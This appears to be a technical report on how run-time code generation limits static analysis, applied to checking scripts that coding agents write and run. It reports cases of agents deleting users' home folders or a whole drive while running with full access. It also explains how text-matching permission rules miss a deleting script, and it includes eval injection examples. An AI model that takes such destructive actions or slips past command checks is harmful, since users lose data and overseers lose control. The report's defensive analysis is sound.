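# Dynamic evaluation and run-time code generation as limits on static analysis

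## What static analysis promises, and what changes when code is written during the run

Static analysis means drawing conclusions about a program's behaviour from its text, without running the program on its real inputs. Compilers use it to reject faulty code, and security reviewers use it to look for flaws before software goes into service. Its conclusions apply to the text that the tool read, but many programs create more code after they start. In dynamic evaluation, a program turns data, usually a string, into code and executes it during the run, as with Python's `eval` and `exec` functions. Run-time code generation is the broader term for creating any new code during a run, including a script that a program saves to disk and then starts. Agents built on language models routinely write and start scripts, so the code that deletes a file may not have existed when somebody last checked the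 system.

### What an analyser derives from a text

A static analyser is itself a program, and its input is the text of another program. Consider five lines of Python:

```python
n = int(input())
if n < 0:
    n = -n
m = n + 1
print(100 / m)
```

Line 1 reads a whole number from the user. Lines 2 and 3 reverse its sign if it is negative, line 4 adds one, and line 5 prints 100 divided by the result. A division by zero would crash the program, and there are too many possible inputs to rule this out by testing each one.

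An analyser works with descriptions of values instead. After line 1, `n` may be any whole number. Execution reaches line 3 only when `n` is below zero, so after line 3 `n` is above zero. On the path that skips line 3, `n` is zero or more. The two paths meet before line 4, so `n` is at least 0 there, and after line 4 `m` is at least 1. Line 5 therefore never divides by zero. This conclusion holds for every input, and the analyser reaches it without running the program. However, it rules out only division by zero. If the user types a word in place of a number, line 1 still fails with a different error.

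Analysers can make two kinds of error. One that ignores the test in line 2 must allow for `n` being −1 at line 4 and `m` being 0 at line 5, so it raises a false alarm, warning of a crash that no run can produce. If lines 2 and 3 were deleted, typing −1 would crash the program. An analyser that assumed users type only positive numbers would still pass it, and the crash would be a missed behaviour.

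A sound analysis covers every behaviour that the program can show, so a program it reports as safe is safe. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues, 2015) explains that a sound analysis also admits some behaviours that never occur, to keep the computation manageable. The fewer of these impossible behaviours an analysis reports, the more precise it is. The analyser that ignored line 2 was sound but imprecise.

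Specialists use "sound" in more than one way, which causes confusion. Smaragdakis's *From Soundiness to Soundness* reduces these uses to a single formula, in which an analysis is sound if its claims are true. What soundness requires therefore depends on the claim. With a bug finder, the claim is that each warning is a real bug, so a sound bug finder raises no false alarms. With a verifier, the claim is that no errors of a certain kind remain, so a sound verifier misses no errors of that kind.

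A safety guarantee is the kind of claim a verifier makes, because it covers every run of the program. If the analysis omits even one behaviour, that behaviour may be the harmful one, so the absence of warnings is evidence of safety but not a guarantee. Much useful software relies on such evidence. Livshits and colleagues argue that most applications of static analysis, including bug detectors and even security analyses, do not need soundness. They also report that they know of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that does not make deliberately unsound choices. A guarantee therefore requires more than the usual tools are designed to provide, even for programs that do not generate code as they run.

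### The analysed program and the executed program

Put one more line into the original example, between lines 4 and 5:

```python
exec(input())
```

The new line reads a second piece of text from the user and runs it as Python. If the user types `m = 0`, the division fails. The analyser read only six lines (the analysed program), but the code that runs (the executed program) also includes a seventh, which the user typed. The analyser was right that `m` is at least 1 after line 4, but the typed code can change `m` before the division.

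An analyser that reaches such a line can assume that the new code might do anything. This is sound, but it discards every fact about whatever the new code could touch. The alternative is to assume that the new code does nothing. Livshits and colleagues describe this as conventional, and say that a practical analyser may treat `eval` as having no effect unless it can work out the string in advance. Smaragdakis describes a "defensive" analysis for Java that gives some idea of how much a cautious analyser leaves unanswered. It reports a variable's possible values only when the list is certain to be complete, and it produced an answer for about 40% of the variables in realistic programs. The figure does not carry over directly to `exec`, because Java's dynamic features are different and other difficulties, such as several threads running at once, contribute to the gaps.

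A static analyser finishes before the run begins, so any code created later is part of the executed program but not of the analysed one. Code that exists before the run can also be missed, because a library can be on the disk without anyone giving it to the analyser. A call such as `exec("m = 0")` causes no problem, because the new code is a constant in the source text and an analyser can read it like any other line. Problems arise when the string depends on something that only the run supplies, whether it is executed through `exec` or through one of the many other mechanisms that languages and operating systems offer.

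### Policy, monitor and authority

A policy is a rule that permits some programs, or some runs of a program, and forbids others. An example is "Delete nothing outside the project folder." *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) defines a policy more generally as a true-or-false test on the set of all runs a program can have.

A monitor watches a running program's security-relevant actions and can stop one before it happens. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* trace the idea to Anderson's 1972 "reference monitor", which gets control at every event relevant to the policy and must withstand tampering.

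Authority is the set of effects that running code can cause, directly or through others that act for it. Karp (2026) distinguishes it from permission with the example of a service that updates a database on request. Someone with permission to call the service has the authority to make that update.

Schneider does not count compilers and theorem provers as monitors, because they deduce facts about all possible runs from a static text, whereas a monitor has only the steps that one run has taken so far. A monitor therefore does not need the program's text, which is useful when that text has not been written yet, but it cannot look ahead. Theorems limit both what static analysers can decide and what monitors can enforce.

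### How an agent's output becomes a running process

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model working in a loop with a harness, the ordinary software that passes the model's tool calls to the computer and returns the results. A tool call is a request, in a fixed format, for an action such as reading a file or running a command. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), an engineering article from OpenAI, stresses that the model "only proposes a tool call" and cannot carry it out.

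The loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, shows the steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example in which the model's output includes a structured record with the name of a tool (`shell`), a command (`cat README.md`, which prints a file) and the folder to run it in. At this point the command is still text. The harness parses the record and checks it against any permission rules it has. It then asks the operating system to start a process, a running instance of a program with its own memory and access rights. When the process finishes, the harness adds its output to the text it sends to the model next. The loop continues until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call.

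OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide to a tool that the company has since replaced, contains a minimal harness in about a page of Python. The harness runs the model's command with one call to `subprocess.run`, beneath a comment that reads "here we just trust the command!" Microsoft documents the same arrangement for a newer version of the tool, in which the model returns items that describe commands and the developer's own code runs them. The harness is thus a natural place to check commands. However, the harness has only the command, which can start a program whose text is somewhere else.

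By default, the new process also has all of the user's rights. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this in *Paradigm Regained* (2003) with Solitaire, which needs only a window to draw in and perhaps one file for a saved game. On widely used operating systems, it runs with all of the user's authority, so it could read the user's email without breaking any rule.

### One deletion and four moments for a check

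Suppose that a user asks an agent to delete old build files, the leftovers that accumulate when a programmer compiles a project repeatedly. The agent writes a script and saves it as `clean.py`:

```python
import shutil
with open("clean.cfg") as f:
    target = f.read().strip()
shutil.rmtree(target)
```

The script reads a directory name from the configuration file `clean.cfg` and deletes that directory and everything in it. The agent then issues the command `python clean.py`. If the configuration file contains `build/old`, the script does what the user asked. If it contains the path of the user's home directory, the same four lines delete the user's documents.

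A check can take place at four moments, and the material available to it differs each time.

| Moment | What a checker can inspect | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves the task | The request, the harness and its settings, the authority that the agent's processes will have | Whether the agent will write a script at all, its text, the command, the target |
| The agent writes `clean.py` | The full text of the script | Which directory it will delete, and whether the file will stay as it is |
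| The agent issues `python clean.py` | The text of the command and, if the checker opens them, the current script and configuration file | What the two files will contain when Python reads them |
| The script deletes | The actual path in each request to the operating system | Whether the user wanted those files gone |

At the time of approval, the script does not exist, so static analysis can cover at most the harness. The program that runs will also include four lines that the model has not yet written.

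Once the agent has saved `clean.py`, there is a complete script to analyse. The script generates no code of its own, so if the analyser also has the Python library that it imports, the program analysed can be the same as the program executed, which was not possible for the run of the agent. But the analyser still lacks the script's data. A sound analysis can establish that the script deletes some directory that the user has the right to delete, which is too imprecise to distinguish the clean-up from the disaster. Miller and Shapiro find the same difficulty in the Unix copy command `cp`, which receives file names as strings and must therefore be able to open any file that the user might name.

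The command `python clean.py` contains less information than the script it runs, and nothing in it indicates deletion. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, permission rules for shell commands match the text of the command. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's rules for files do not apply to a Python script that opens files itself. *Permissions and sandboxing*, course slides from UT Austin, gives the example of a rule against `rm -rf`, the usual Unix command for removing a directory tree. The rule blocks commands that begin with those characters but does not stop a script that deletes. A more thorough checker could open both files at this point and find the directory name, but its finding would hold only if neither file changed before Python read it.

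When the deletion starts, the operating system receives the actual path and can refuse to delete it. The optional sandbox in Claude Code works at this level. Anthropic states that the sandbox is off by default and that the operating system enforces its limits on a command and any processes the command starts. These limits would protect the home folder but not a wanted directory inside the project, because sandboxed commands can by default write to the agent's working folder.

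Mistakes about the target do happen. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the model had tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, at a temporary directory, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. The agent was typically running with full access and no sandbox. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI-generated script wipes developer's hard drive* (2026) relays a Reddit post about a case even closer to `clean.py`, though it rests on one user's word. A developer reportedly asked Codex for a script to remove Python's cache folders, and the script emptied a whole drive. According to the post, the cause was a backslash that did not work as intended when one command interpreter, PowerShell, passed the path to another. The whole script was available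 to read before it ran, but to spot the error a reader would have needed to know exactly how the two interpreters treat a quotation mark.

There is something to check at each moment, from what a process will be allowed to do before it starts to the path of a directory just before it is deleted. At which of these moments can anyone give a guarantee, and what can they guarantee?

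## The ways a program can run new code, and what each hides from an analyser

The mechanisms for running new code differ in how much of that code is unknown until the program runs. In some, only a single word is unknown, while others load an entire program from elsewhere. They also differ in how much of the existing program the new code can change.

### Code that joins a running program

JavaScript's `eval` function takes a string, parses it as source code and executes it immediately. Richards, Hammer and colleagues, in *The Eval that Men Do*, give an example in which a web page picks a message by name:

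```js
eval("Resource.message_" + validate(input))
```

Before the program runs, an analyser has the text `Resource.message_` and the code of `validate`, but not the ending, which the user supplies. If `validate` allows only letters, the line reads one message, but if it allows a semicolon, the user can add a second statement of any kind. The program does not need `eval` here, as Richards and colleagues point out, because `Resource["message_" + input]` reads the same message and treats the input only as a name. JavaScript can also run text as code in other ways, such as through the `Function` constructor and `setTimeout`, so a search for the word `eval` does not find every case.

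Python's `exec` runs statements, and a program can join known text to unknown text:

```python
formula = input()
exec("total = " + formula)
```

The analyser can determine that the new code begins by assigning a value to `total`, but not what the code does after that. For example, a user who types `0; n = -1` sets `total` to 0 and then changes `n` to -1. Real Python's reference page *exec()* notes that the function also accepts a compiled code object, in which case there may never be any source text to read.

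A Python program can also choose a module, a file of reusable code, while it runs:

```python
name = input()
plugin = importlib.import_module(name)
```

Importing a module executes its code. Often every module that a program might import is already on the disk and the program only chooses among them at run time, so an analyser with access to the whole disk could examine each one. However, a program can also create modules after it starts and then import them. The documentation for Python's *importlib* advises such programs to call `invalidate_caches()` so that the import system notices the new files. In that case, neither the module's code nor its name is available to an analyser before the program runs.

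In Java, a feature called reflection lets a program find classes and methods by name:

```java
Class c = Class.forName(className);
Method m = c.getDeclaredMethod(methodName);
m.invoke(c.newInstance());
```

The first line finds a class, the second finds one of its methods, and the third creates an object of that class and calls the method on it. All the methods may exist before the run, but the analyser must work out which one the program will call. Li, Tan and Xue (2017), in *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection*, explain that the names may come from configuration files, encrypted strings or the internet. If an analyser cannot work out a name, its call graph (its map of which methods call which) lacks a connection, and the analyser also misses the values passed through that call. *In Defense of Soundiness* warns that an analysis of the Eclipse development environment will probably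 leave out most of the program unless it at least partly handles reflection.

With Java class loading, the class itself can be new. Inside a class loader, a program can turn an array of bytes into a class:

```java
byte[] code = download();
Class c = defineClass(null, code, 0, code.length);
```

Before the program runs, the loader exists but no part of the class does. The new class can also change the effect of lines that the analyser has already read. For example, if the program calls `shape.draw()` and the loaded class is a new kind of shape, the call can reach a `draw` method that did not exist during the analysis. Smaragdakis and Kastrinis (2018), in *Defensive Points-To Analysis*, list this as a possible effect of "opaque code", their term for code and language features that an analyser cannot examine.

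The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, has its own `eval` and a related command, `source`:

```sh
eval "rm -r $target"
source settings.sh
```

The first line builds a command from a variable and then parses the result as new shell code. If `target` contains `build/old; ls`, the shell deletes the folder `build/old` and then runs `ls`. Without `eval`, `rm -r "$target"` would treat the semicolon as part of a file name. The second line runs the commands in `settings.sh` inside the current shell. An analyser can find the file's name in the script, but it can read the contents only if the file already exists. If the file defines a function called `rm`, every later `rm` in the script runs that function instead of the usual deletion command.

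### Code that runs in a process of its own

A program can also hand new code to an interpreter, a program that executes the text of other programs:

```sh
python -c "$code"
```

An analyser that reads this shell script finds a call to Python, and it could also have Python's source code. But what the command does depends on the contents of `code`, which may not exist yet and are in a different language from the script. It also depends on where the command runs, because an interpreter started with `-c` puts the current directory at the start of its module search path, according to Python's documentation.

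In write-then-run, the program saves the new code to a file first:

```python
with open("job.py", "w") as f:
    f.write(text)
subprocess.run(["python", "job.py"])
```

The file name and the command exist before the run, but the contents of `text` may not. Writing a file and starting a program are ordinary operations, and neither looks like dynamic evaluation on its own. To recognise the pattern, an analyser has to work out that line 3 starts the file that line 2 writes. This is harder if the program computes the file name, or if one program writes the file and another starts it, as when an agent issues the two steps as separate tool calls.

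Finally, a command can fetch code from another computer and run it at once:

```sh
curl -s "$url" | sh
```

Here `curl` downloads text from a web address and passes it directly to the shell. None of the new code needs to be on the machine beforehand. Someone could download and read the text first, but the server can send different text in response to the next request.

A separate process normally has its own memory, so it cannot change the variables of the program that started it. If a sound analyser has established that `n` is at least zero, it can keep that fact after a call to `subprocess.run`. But it loses its facts about the files and services that the new process can reach. An agent's user may care more about these than about the program's variables, since the files can include documents in the user's home folder.

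### Input, scope and reflective power

Code added at run time can limit static analysis more in some languages than in others. *What We Eval in the Shadows* (Goel, Donat-Bouillud and colleagues, 2021) compares language designs by the form of the input, the scope in which the new code runs (the set of names it can use), and the reflective operations available to it, which let code inspect or change the program it is part of.

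| Language | Input | Scope | Reach of reflective operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia | Expression | Top level | Data |
| Java | Bytecode | Class loader | Data |
| JavaScript | Text | Current scope or top level | Data |
| R | Expression | Chosen by the program | Data, call stack, environments |

The form of the input, such as a string, an expression or bytecode, matters least to an analyser. An expression is code that a parser has already turned into a tree of operations, and bytecode is the compiled form of a Java class. R, a language for statistics, requires an expression, but its `parse` function produces one from any string, so a program can still run unknown text. Goel and colleagues likewise observe that differences in input mostly affect users, who seem more comfortable with strings.

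Scope matters much more, because it determines what the new code can read and change directly. In Java, a newly loaded class can use the classes visible to its loader. In Julia, another language for scientific computing, `eval` can change only global variables. Julia's designers also made methods defined inside `eval` visible only at well-defined points, so that already optimised code stays valid. In R, the program can run the code in any environment (a table of names and their values) that it can access. *First-Class Environments in R* (Goel and Vitek, 2021) describes how a function can obtain its caller's environment, check whether it contains a variable `x`, and rename that variable to `y`.

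R's reflective operations also let evaluated code inspect the call stack (the list of function calls in progress) and reach the variables of functions further up. Choosing a harmless environment for the new code therefore does not by itself protect other environments.

The comparison does not include Python, which is closer to R than it first appears. *PEP 667* (Shannon and Gao, 2021) describes the behaviour that Python adopted in version 3.13. At the top level of a file, `exec` works on the program's real variables. Inside a function, it works by default on a copy of the local variables. If the earlier division example were inside a function, a user who typed `m = 0` would change only the copy, and the division would succeed. However, *PEP 667* also gives an example in which a function changes its caller's variables through `sys._getframe(1).f_locals`, and typed code can change the real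 `m` in the same way. The copy prevents accidental changes, but a sound analysis must also account for strings that change the real variables.

### Direct and indirect `eval` in JavaScript

In JavaScript, the scope depends on how the program calls `eval`. A direct call has the form `eval(...)`, and the new code can use the local variables at that point in the program. An indirect call reaches the same function in some other way, such as through a second name for it, and the new code can use only global names. Richards and colleagues illustrate the power of a direct call with a function called `Point`, adapted here:

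```js
function Point() {
  let x = 0, y = 0;
  return {
    read: name => eval(name),
    write: (name, value) => eval(name + "=" + value)
  };
}
```

Each call to `Point` creates two local variables, `x` and `y`, and returns an object with two functions that can use them. Code outside `Point` cannot refer to these variables by name, and JavaScript programmers often use this arrangement to keep data private. After `p = Point()`, the call `p.read("x")` evaluates the string `x` and returns 0. The call `p.write("x", 5)` evaluates `x=5` and changes `x` to 5.

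Neither function checks that the string it receives is the name of a variable. The call `p.read("y = 99")` looks like a read, but it changes `y`. Any caller can run code of its choice with full access to the variables meant to be private. An analyser could list every way that `x` can change from these few lines if they didn't use `eval`, but because they do, it has to account for every string that any caller might pass.

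Suppose the programmer writes `const run = eval` and replaces both calls with `run(...)`. These calls are indirect, so `x` now means the global variable `x`. If there is none, reading `x` causes an error, as MDN's reference page *eval()* shows with a similar function. `Point` no longer works, but its local variables are private again, so an analyser can keep what it knows about them. The new code can still access global names and redefine built-in objects such as `Array`. The change also makes `eval` harder to find, because the word no longer appears where the program calls the function.

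Strict mode, an optional set of tighter rules for JavaScript, only partly limits what `eval` can do to local variables. According to O'Reilly's programming manual *JavaScript*, code evaluated in strict mode can read and set local variables but cannot define new ones in the local scope. MDN's examples also show that new declarations stay inside the evaluated code. Strict mode would therefore not protect `x` in `Point`, since the string `x=5` sets a variable that already exists. Goel and colleagues disagree, writing that strict mode limits `eval` to global names.

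According to MDN, minifiers, which shorten variable names to make files smaller, do not rename variables that a direct `eval` might need.

### How one `eval` undoes a sound analysis

The damage is easiest to see in R, because almost everything in an R program is a call to a function that the program can redefine, including arithmetic and assignment. Take three lines:

```r
x <- 3
eval(parse(text = readLines("extra.txt")))
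y <- x + 1
```

Line 1 sets `x` to 3. Line 2 reads text from the file `extra.txt`, turns it into an expression and runs it. Line 3 adds one to `x` and stores the result in `y`. The file does not exist when the analysis runs.

After line 1, the analyser has recorded that `x` is 3. It also relies on `+` meaning addition and `<-` meaning assignment, which a human reader would hardly notice. Without line 2, it would conclude that line 3 sets `y` to 4.

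A sound result for line 2 has to cover every text that the file could contain. One possible text is `x <- 10`, and there is a similar text for any other value, so the analyser has to allow for all of them. Another possible text is:

```r
`+` <- function(a, b) a * b
```

With this definition, `+` multiplies, so line 3 sets `y` to 3. The file could redefine `<-` in the same way, and then line 3 might not create `y`. Goel and colleagues give the example of a `+` that opens a network connection.

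| What the analyser needs to know | After line 1 | After line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The value of `x` | 3 | Any value, or `x` no longer exists |
| The meaning of `+` | Addition | Any function |
| The meaning of `<-` | Assignment | Any function |
| The effect of `y <- x + 1` | Sets `y` to 4 | Any effect that R code can have |

If the next line is `z <- 5`, the analyser still cannot infer that `z` is 5, because the new code may have redefined `<-`. In Python, variable assignment is part of the grammar and no program can redefine it. The analyser can therefore infer that `z` is 5 from the line `z = 5` after an unknown `exec`, unless the new code has left something running that can change `z`.

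In R, a single `eval` makes the analyser lose all information about the program's state and the meaning of its names. Goel and colleagues state this as a general result, but it is too strong for Java. When Smaragdakis and Kastrinis ran their defensive analysis on large Java programs, it gave guaranteed answers for 34% to 74% of the local variables that a conventional unsound analysis covers, even on the worst assumptions about opaque code. This is possible because other code cannot assign to a Java method's local variables. After `x = new A(); y = x;`, the variable `y` refers to the new object, whatever code the program loads elsewhere. An object's fields have no such protection once unknown code can reach the object. The guarantee also depends on unknown code respecting Java's type rules.

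A severe loss of precision may also make the analysis too slow to finish. *In Defense of Soundiness* notes that imprecise analyses compute huge results, so an analyser that stays sound after `eval` can become unusable as well as uninformative. Goel and colleagues call the common alternative, assuming that `eval` does nothing, unduly optimistic.

### Unknown code, unknown surroundings and replaced code

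In the R example, the analyser did not have the text that ran. An analyser can also have the full text and still be wrong about what it will do when run, either because the text depends on its surroundings or because someone replaces it after the check. These two problems need different remedies, though people often treat them as one. Variants of `clean.py`, the script that deletes old build files, show each separately.

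**The code is unknown.** In the first variant, the configuration file contains Python code and not the name of a directory:

```python
with open("clean.cfg") as f:
    exec(f.read())
```

An analyser could conclude from the original script that the program deletes some directory, but it cannot conclude even that from these two lines, because `clean.cfg` might contain a deletion, a download or nothing at all. If the file already exists, the analyser can open it and examine the code inside, though that code may in turn call `exec` on something else.

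**The code is known, but its surroundings are not.** The second variant has no configuration file and creates no code:

```python
import shutil
shutil.rmtree("build/old")
```

The script may not delete the folder a reader would expect, even though its text is complete and the path is a constant. Python has to find a file that matches the name `shutil`. As a copy of Python's documentation on CoCalc explains, the command `python clean.py` puts the script's own folder at the start of the search path. If that folder contains another file called `shutil.py`, Python imports it instead of the standard module, and the file's `rmtree` function can do anything. The environment variable `PYTHONPATH` can also change where Python looks. The path `build/old` is relative to the folder in which the process starts, so running the same script from the wrong folder can delete part of a different project.

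The script's text is complete, so the remedy is to fix the environment it runs in rather than to read it more closely. Running `python -I clean.py` starts Python in isolated mode, which leaves the script's folder off the search path and ignores `PYTHONPATH`. Replacing `build/old` with a full path removes the dependence on the starting folder.

The effect of evaluating a string can depend on whether the call is direct or indirect, so an analyser may be unable to determine the effect even when it has the string. MDN gives the example of a JavaScript string containing `new Map()`. If a function defines its own class called `Map` and evaluates the string with a direct call, the string creates an object of that class. With an indirect call, it creates a standard `Map`.

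**Someone replaces the code after the check.** Now suppose that the surroundings are fixed and that a checker, `check.py`, examines the script before it runs:

```sh
python check.py clean.py
python clean.py
```

When one command checks `clean.py` and a second runs it, each opens the file separately. Between the two, another program, or the agent that wrote the script, can replace the file's contents. The checker's finding is then correct for the text it read, but different text runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

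A running program can also replace a module's code by calling Python's `importlib.reload`, which executes the module's file again and so picks up any edits. To save time, Python stores a compiled version of an imported module and by default reuses it if the recorded modification time and size match those of the source file. Someone who alters only the compiled version can therefore make Python run code that does not appear in the source.

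A shorter interval between the check and the run makes replacement less likely but does not prevent it. A better remedy is to read the file once, and then check and run the same copy:

```python
with open("clean.py") as f:
    text = f.read()
if approved(text):
    exec(text)
```

Here `approved` stands for whatever check the harness applies. A later edit to `clean.py` has no effect, because the program executes the string it has just checked. `exec`, which causes the problem in the first variant, is part of the solution here. But the protection covers only that string. If the script imports `shutil`, Python looks for that module after the check, so someone could still replace the file it finds.

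## What can be decided before a run and what can be enforced during it

For any analyser, there are scripts whose behaviour it cannot determine, however much time and memory it has. This is true even when the analyser has the script's full text, the script's surroundings are fixed and nobody can replace the file. The limit applies to all programs, including those that never generate code, so it should be kept separate from the difficulties that run-time code adds.

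### A perfect checker would solve the halting problem

A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every program in finite time. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will finish on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in 1936.

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about program behaviour. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. "Prints 7 when given 3" is semantic, whereas "contains the word `rmtree`" is a property of the text, which a text search can check.

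The theorem in its original form concerns the results that programs compute, and deleting a file is an effect, so it is clearer to prove that case directly. Take the policy "Never delete a file outside the build directory." Suppose that somebody has written a checker, `stays_inside`, which accepts the text of any program and always finishes. It returns `True` exactly when no run of the program can break the policy. A few more lines would then solve the halting problem:

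```python
def halts(p, x):
    q = f"""
{p}
compute({x})
import os
os.remove("/home/ana/thesis.txt")
"""
    return not stays_inside(q)
```

Here `p` is the text of a program that defines a function `compute`, and `x` is a number. Assume that `compute` only does whole-number arithmetic in loops, so it deletes no files and cannot fail with an error. The halting problem is undecidable even for programs this simple. The function `halts` builds the text of a second program, `q`, which calls `compute(x)` and then deletes a file in Ana's home folder. It passes this text to the checker without ever running `q`.

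If `compute(x)` finishes, `q` deletes the thesis, so the checker returns `False` and `halts` returns `True`. If `compute(x)` runs forever, `q` never reaches its last line, so the checker returns `True` and `halts` returns `False`. `halts` would therefore be right for every program and every number, which Turing proved impossible, so the checker cannot exist. This kind of proof, which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another, is called a reduction. The same reduction works for sending an email or any other forbidden act, with a different last line in `q`.

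The program `q` contains no `eval` or `exec`, and its text is complete before the run. Undecidability therefore limits the analysis of ordinary programs too. An argument from the halting problem alone that nobody can check an agent's scripts would apply equally to a text editor that a person wrote by hand.

These theorems assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer running without further input must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, so a checker could in principle follow the run until one of these happened. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this is impractical.

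### Cohen's contradictory virus

Cohen applied such reasoning to security early on, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and again in *Computer Viruses* (1987). He defined a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose that a detector can examine any program's text and report correctly whether it is a virus. Cohen describes a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector reports that it is not a virus. Either report is wrong, because the program infects nothing if it is reported to be a virus and spreads if it is reported to be harmless.

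Turing's theorem has a similar proof, in which a program runs a supposed halting checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. In both proofs, the misclassified program depends on the checker. Every checker misclassifies some program, but another checker may classify that program correctly.

Cohen accepted this consequence. His sample virus marks each infected file with the line `1234567`, and he shows how a replacement for the system's run command could refuse to run any file that starts with that line. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it by changing the marker to `123456`. In general, a detector can be written for any particular virus, but an attacker can then write a virus that evades it. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) concludes that the impossibility results are a reason to redefine the problem and look for solutions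 that work well in practice.

Cohen's definition of a virus also covers a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, which is normal. Even a perfect detector of viruses in this sense would therefore flag programs that nobody wants to block. Better analysis would not fix this, because the problem is in the policy.

### Questions that remain decidable

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every program, but many particular programs are easy to check. The analyser in this reference's first example proved that a five-line program never divides by zero, although whether a program divides by zero is undecidable in general.

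A sound checker is also possible if it may reject some safe programs. For the deletion policy, it could accept only scripts in which every deletion has a constant path inside the build directory and no other operation can delete files or start new code. It would reject `clean.py` even when the configuration file contains `build/old`. *Security Policy Enforcement by Automated Program-Rewriting* (Hamlen, 2006) calls this conservative enforcement, and observes that conservatively enforcing one policy means exactly enforcing some stricter policy. Comparing the two policies shows which safe programs are rejected. Blocking every program would conservatively enforce any policy, but the mechanism would be unusable.

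Questions about what a program does within a fixed number of steps are also decidable. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, gives the example "halts within 100 steps". A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, so a checker can run it for 100 steps on every possible string of 100 symbols and see whether it always stops. They count such trial runs as static analysis, provided that the procedure always finishes with an answer. A decidable question can still be impractical to check. If the input consists of zeros and ones, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings to try, which is more than 10³⁰.

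Another option is to require a proof that the program obeys the policy, so that the checker only has to verify the proof. Hamlen and colleagues point out that some policies that are undecidable for programs alone are decidable for pairs of a program and a proof. The difficulty then shifts to producing the proof.

### Generated code as missing information

The discussion so far has not involved code that appears during a run. A precise model of a program and of what an enforcement mechanism can observe helps show what such code adds. Hamlen and colleagues represent a program as a three-tape Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The input tape contains everything that becomes available only as the program runs, such as what a user types. The work tape serves as memory, and the trace tape holds a record of the events that an enforcement mechanism can observe.

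These machines can simulate one another, so according to the paper they can do the equivalent of run-time code generation. A machine that executes new code is therefore an ordinary machine with that code on its input tape. Cohen likewise saw no fundamental distinction between data and programs, because someone can edit text as data and an interpreter can then execute it as a program. So `exec` adds nothing to what programs can compute or to the undecidability of questions about them.

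What the analyser lacks is information. Compare the program `q` with this one:

```python
exec(input())
```

Once `p` and `x` are fixed, the text of `q` determines whether it deletes the thesis, although no method can find the answer for every choice of `p` and `x`. Whether the second program deletes the thesis on its next run depends on what somebody types, which its text does not determine. A hypothetical analyser that could answer every halting question would classify every version of `q` correctly, but it still could not predict the typed line.

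To guarantee safety, an analysis must show that no run could delete a forbidden file. It cannot show this for `exec(input())` if the process has all of the user's rights, because somebody could type a line that deletes the file. Unknown code can thus make the analysis trivial and its result useless. A more useful result requires restricting the code that the program accepts or the effects that the code can have.

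### The harness as an interpreter

The following argument was derived for this report. It treats an agent's harness, together with everything the harness uses to run code, as an interpreter U that takes a program as input.

U receives a program `p` and some data `d`. It either rejects `p`, in which case nothing happens, or carries out the acts that `p` requests. Let `A` be the set of programs that U accepts, `acts(p, d)` the set of acts that U carries out for `p` with data `d`, and `F` the set of forbidden acts. In this case `F` contains every deletion outside the build directory. U satisfies the prohibition for every input if the following is true:

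```text
for every p and every d:  acts(p, d) contains nothing from F
```

A rejected program meets this condition automatically, because U does nothing for it. Only accepted programs can break it, which gives an equivalent condition:

```text
there is no p in A and no d for which acts(p, d) contains something from F
```

U satisfies the prohibition for every input exactly when no program that U accepts can perform the forbidden act. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows two ways to get a guarantee. The builder of the harness can make `A` smaller by rejecting programs based on their text, or change `acts` so that U refuses a forbidden request whichever program makes it.

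Suppose first that U accepts every program and passes each request to the operating system with the user's full rights. One of the accepted programs deletes the user's thesis, so the guarantee fails. Now suppose that U still accepts every program, but that programs can delete files only by calling this function:

```python
def delete(path):
    full = os.path.realpath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/work/build/"):
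        raise PermissionError(path)
    os.remove(full)
```

The function works out the full path, refuses the request if the path is outside the build directory, and otherwise deletes the file. As long as nobody can rearrange the folders between the test and the deletion, the guarantee holds for every program, including those not yet written, because the argument does not depend on the text of `p`. Someone still has to check U, but they can do so before the run because U already exists, and Rice's theorem does not rule out proving facts about one particular program.

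Cohen noticed an extreme case of this in 1987. No virus can spread in a system that only displays files, because nothing a user does can modify a file. He thought such a system might suit a fixed database or mail, but certainly not software development. A coding agent needs many more operations, and each can add to the acts that U has to control.

Rejecting programs by their text can also guarantee safety, so the derivation does not prove that a policy must limit what code can do. It does show that the two approaches differ in how much harmless code they block. If U adds no limits of its own, the reduction from the halting problem rules out a text check that accepts every safe program and rejects every unsafe one, so a check that guarantees safety must reject some harmless programs. The guarded `delete` function rejects no programs and does not interfere with any run that stays inside the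 build directory.

### Testing the premises

Many generators can produce only some programs, so the argument against an unrestricted U, which assumes that any program may arrive, does not apply to them. For example, a template that inserts one of twelve known names into a fixed line can produce only twelve programs, and an analyser can read them all in advance. U could then have all the user's rights and never break the policy, because it would never receive the dangerous programs that it would accept.

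A language model, too, writes only some programs. Let `M` be the set of all programs that the model could produce in any circumstances. A guarantee then requires showing only that no program in both `A` and `M` can perform a forbidden act. A record of harmless scripts does not show this, because it is only a sample of `M`.

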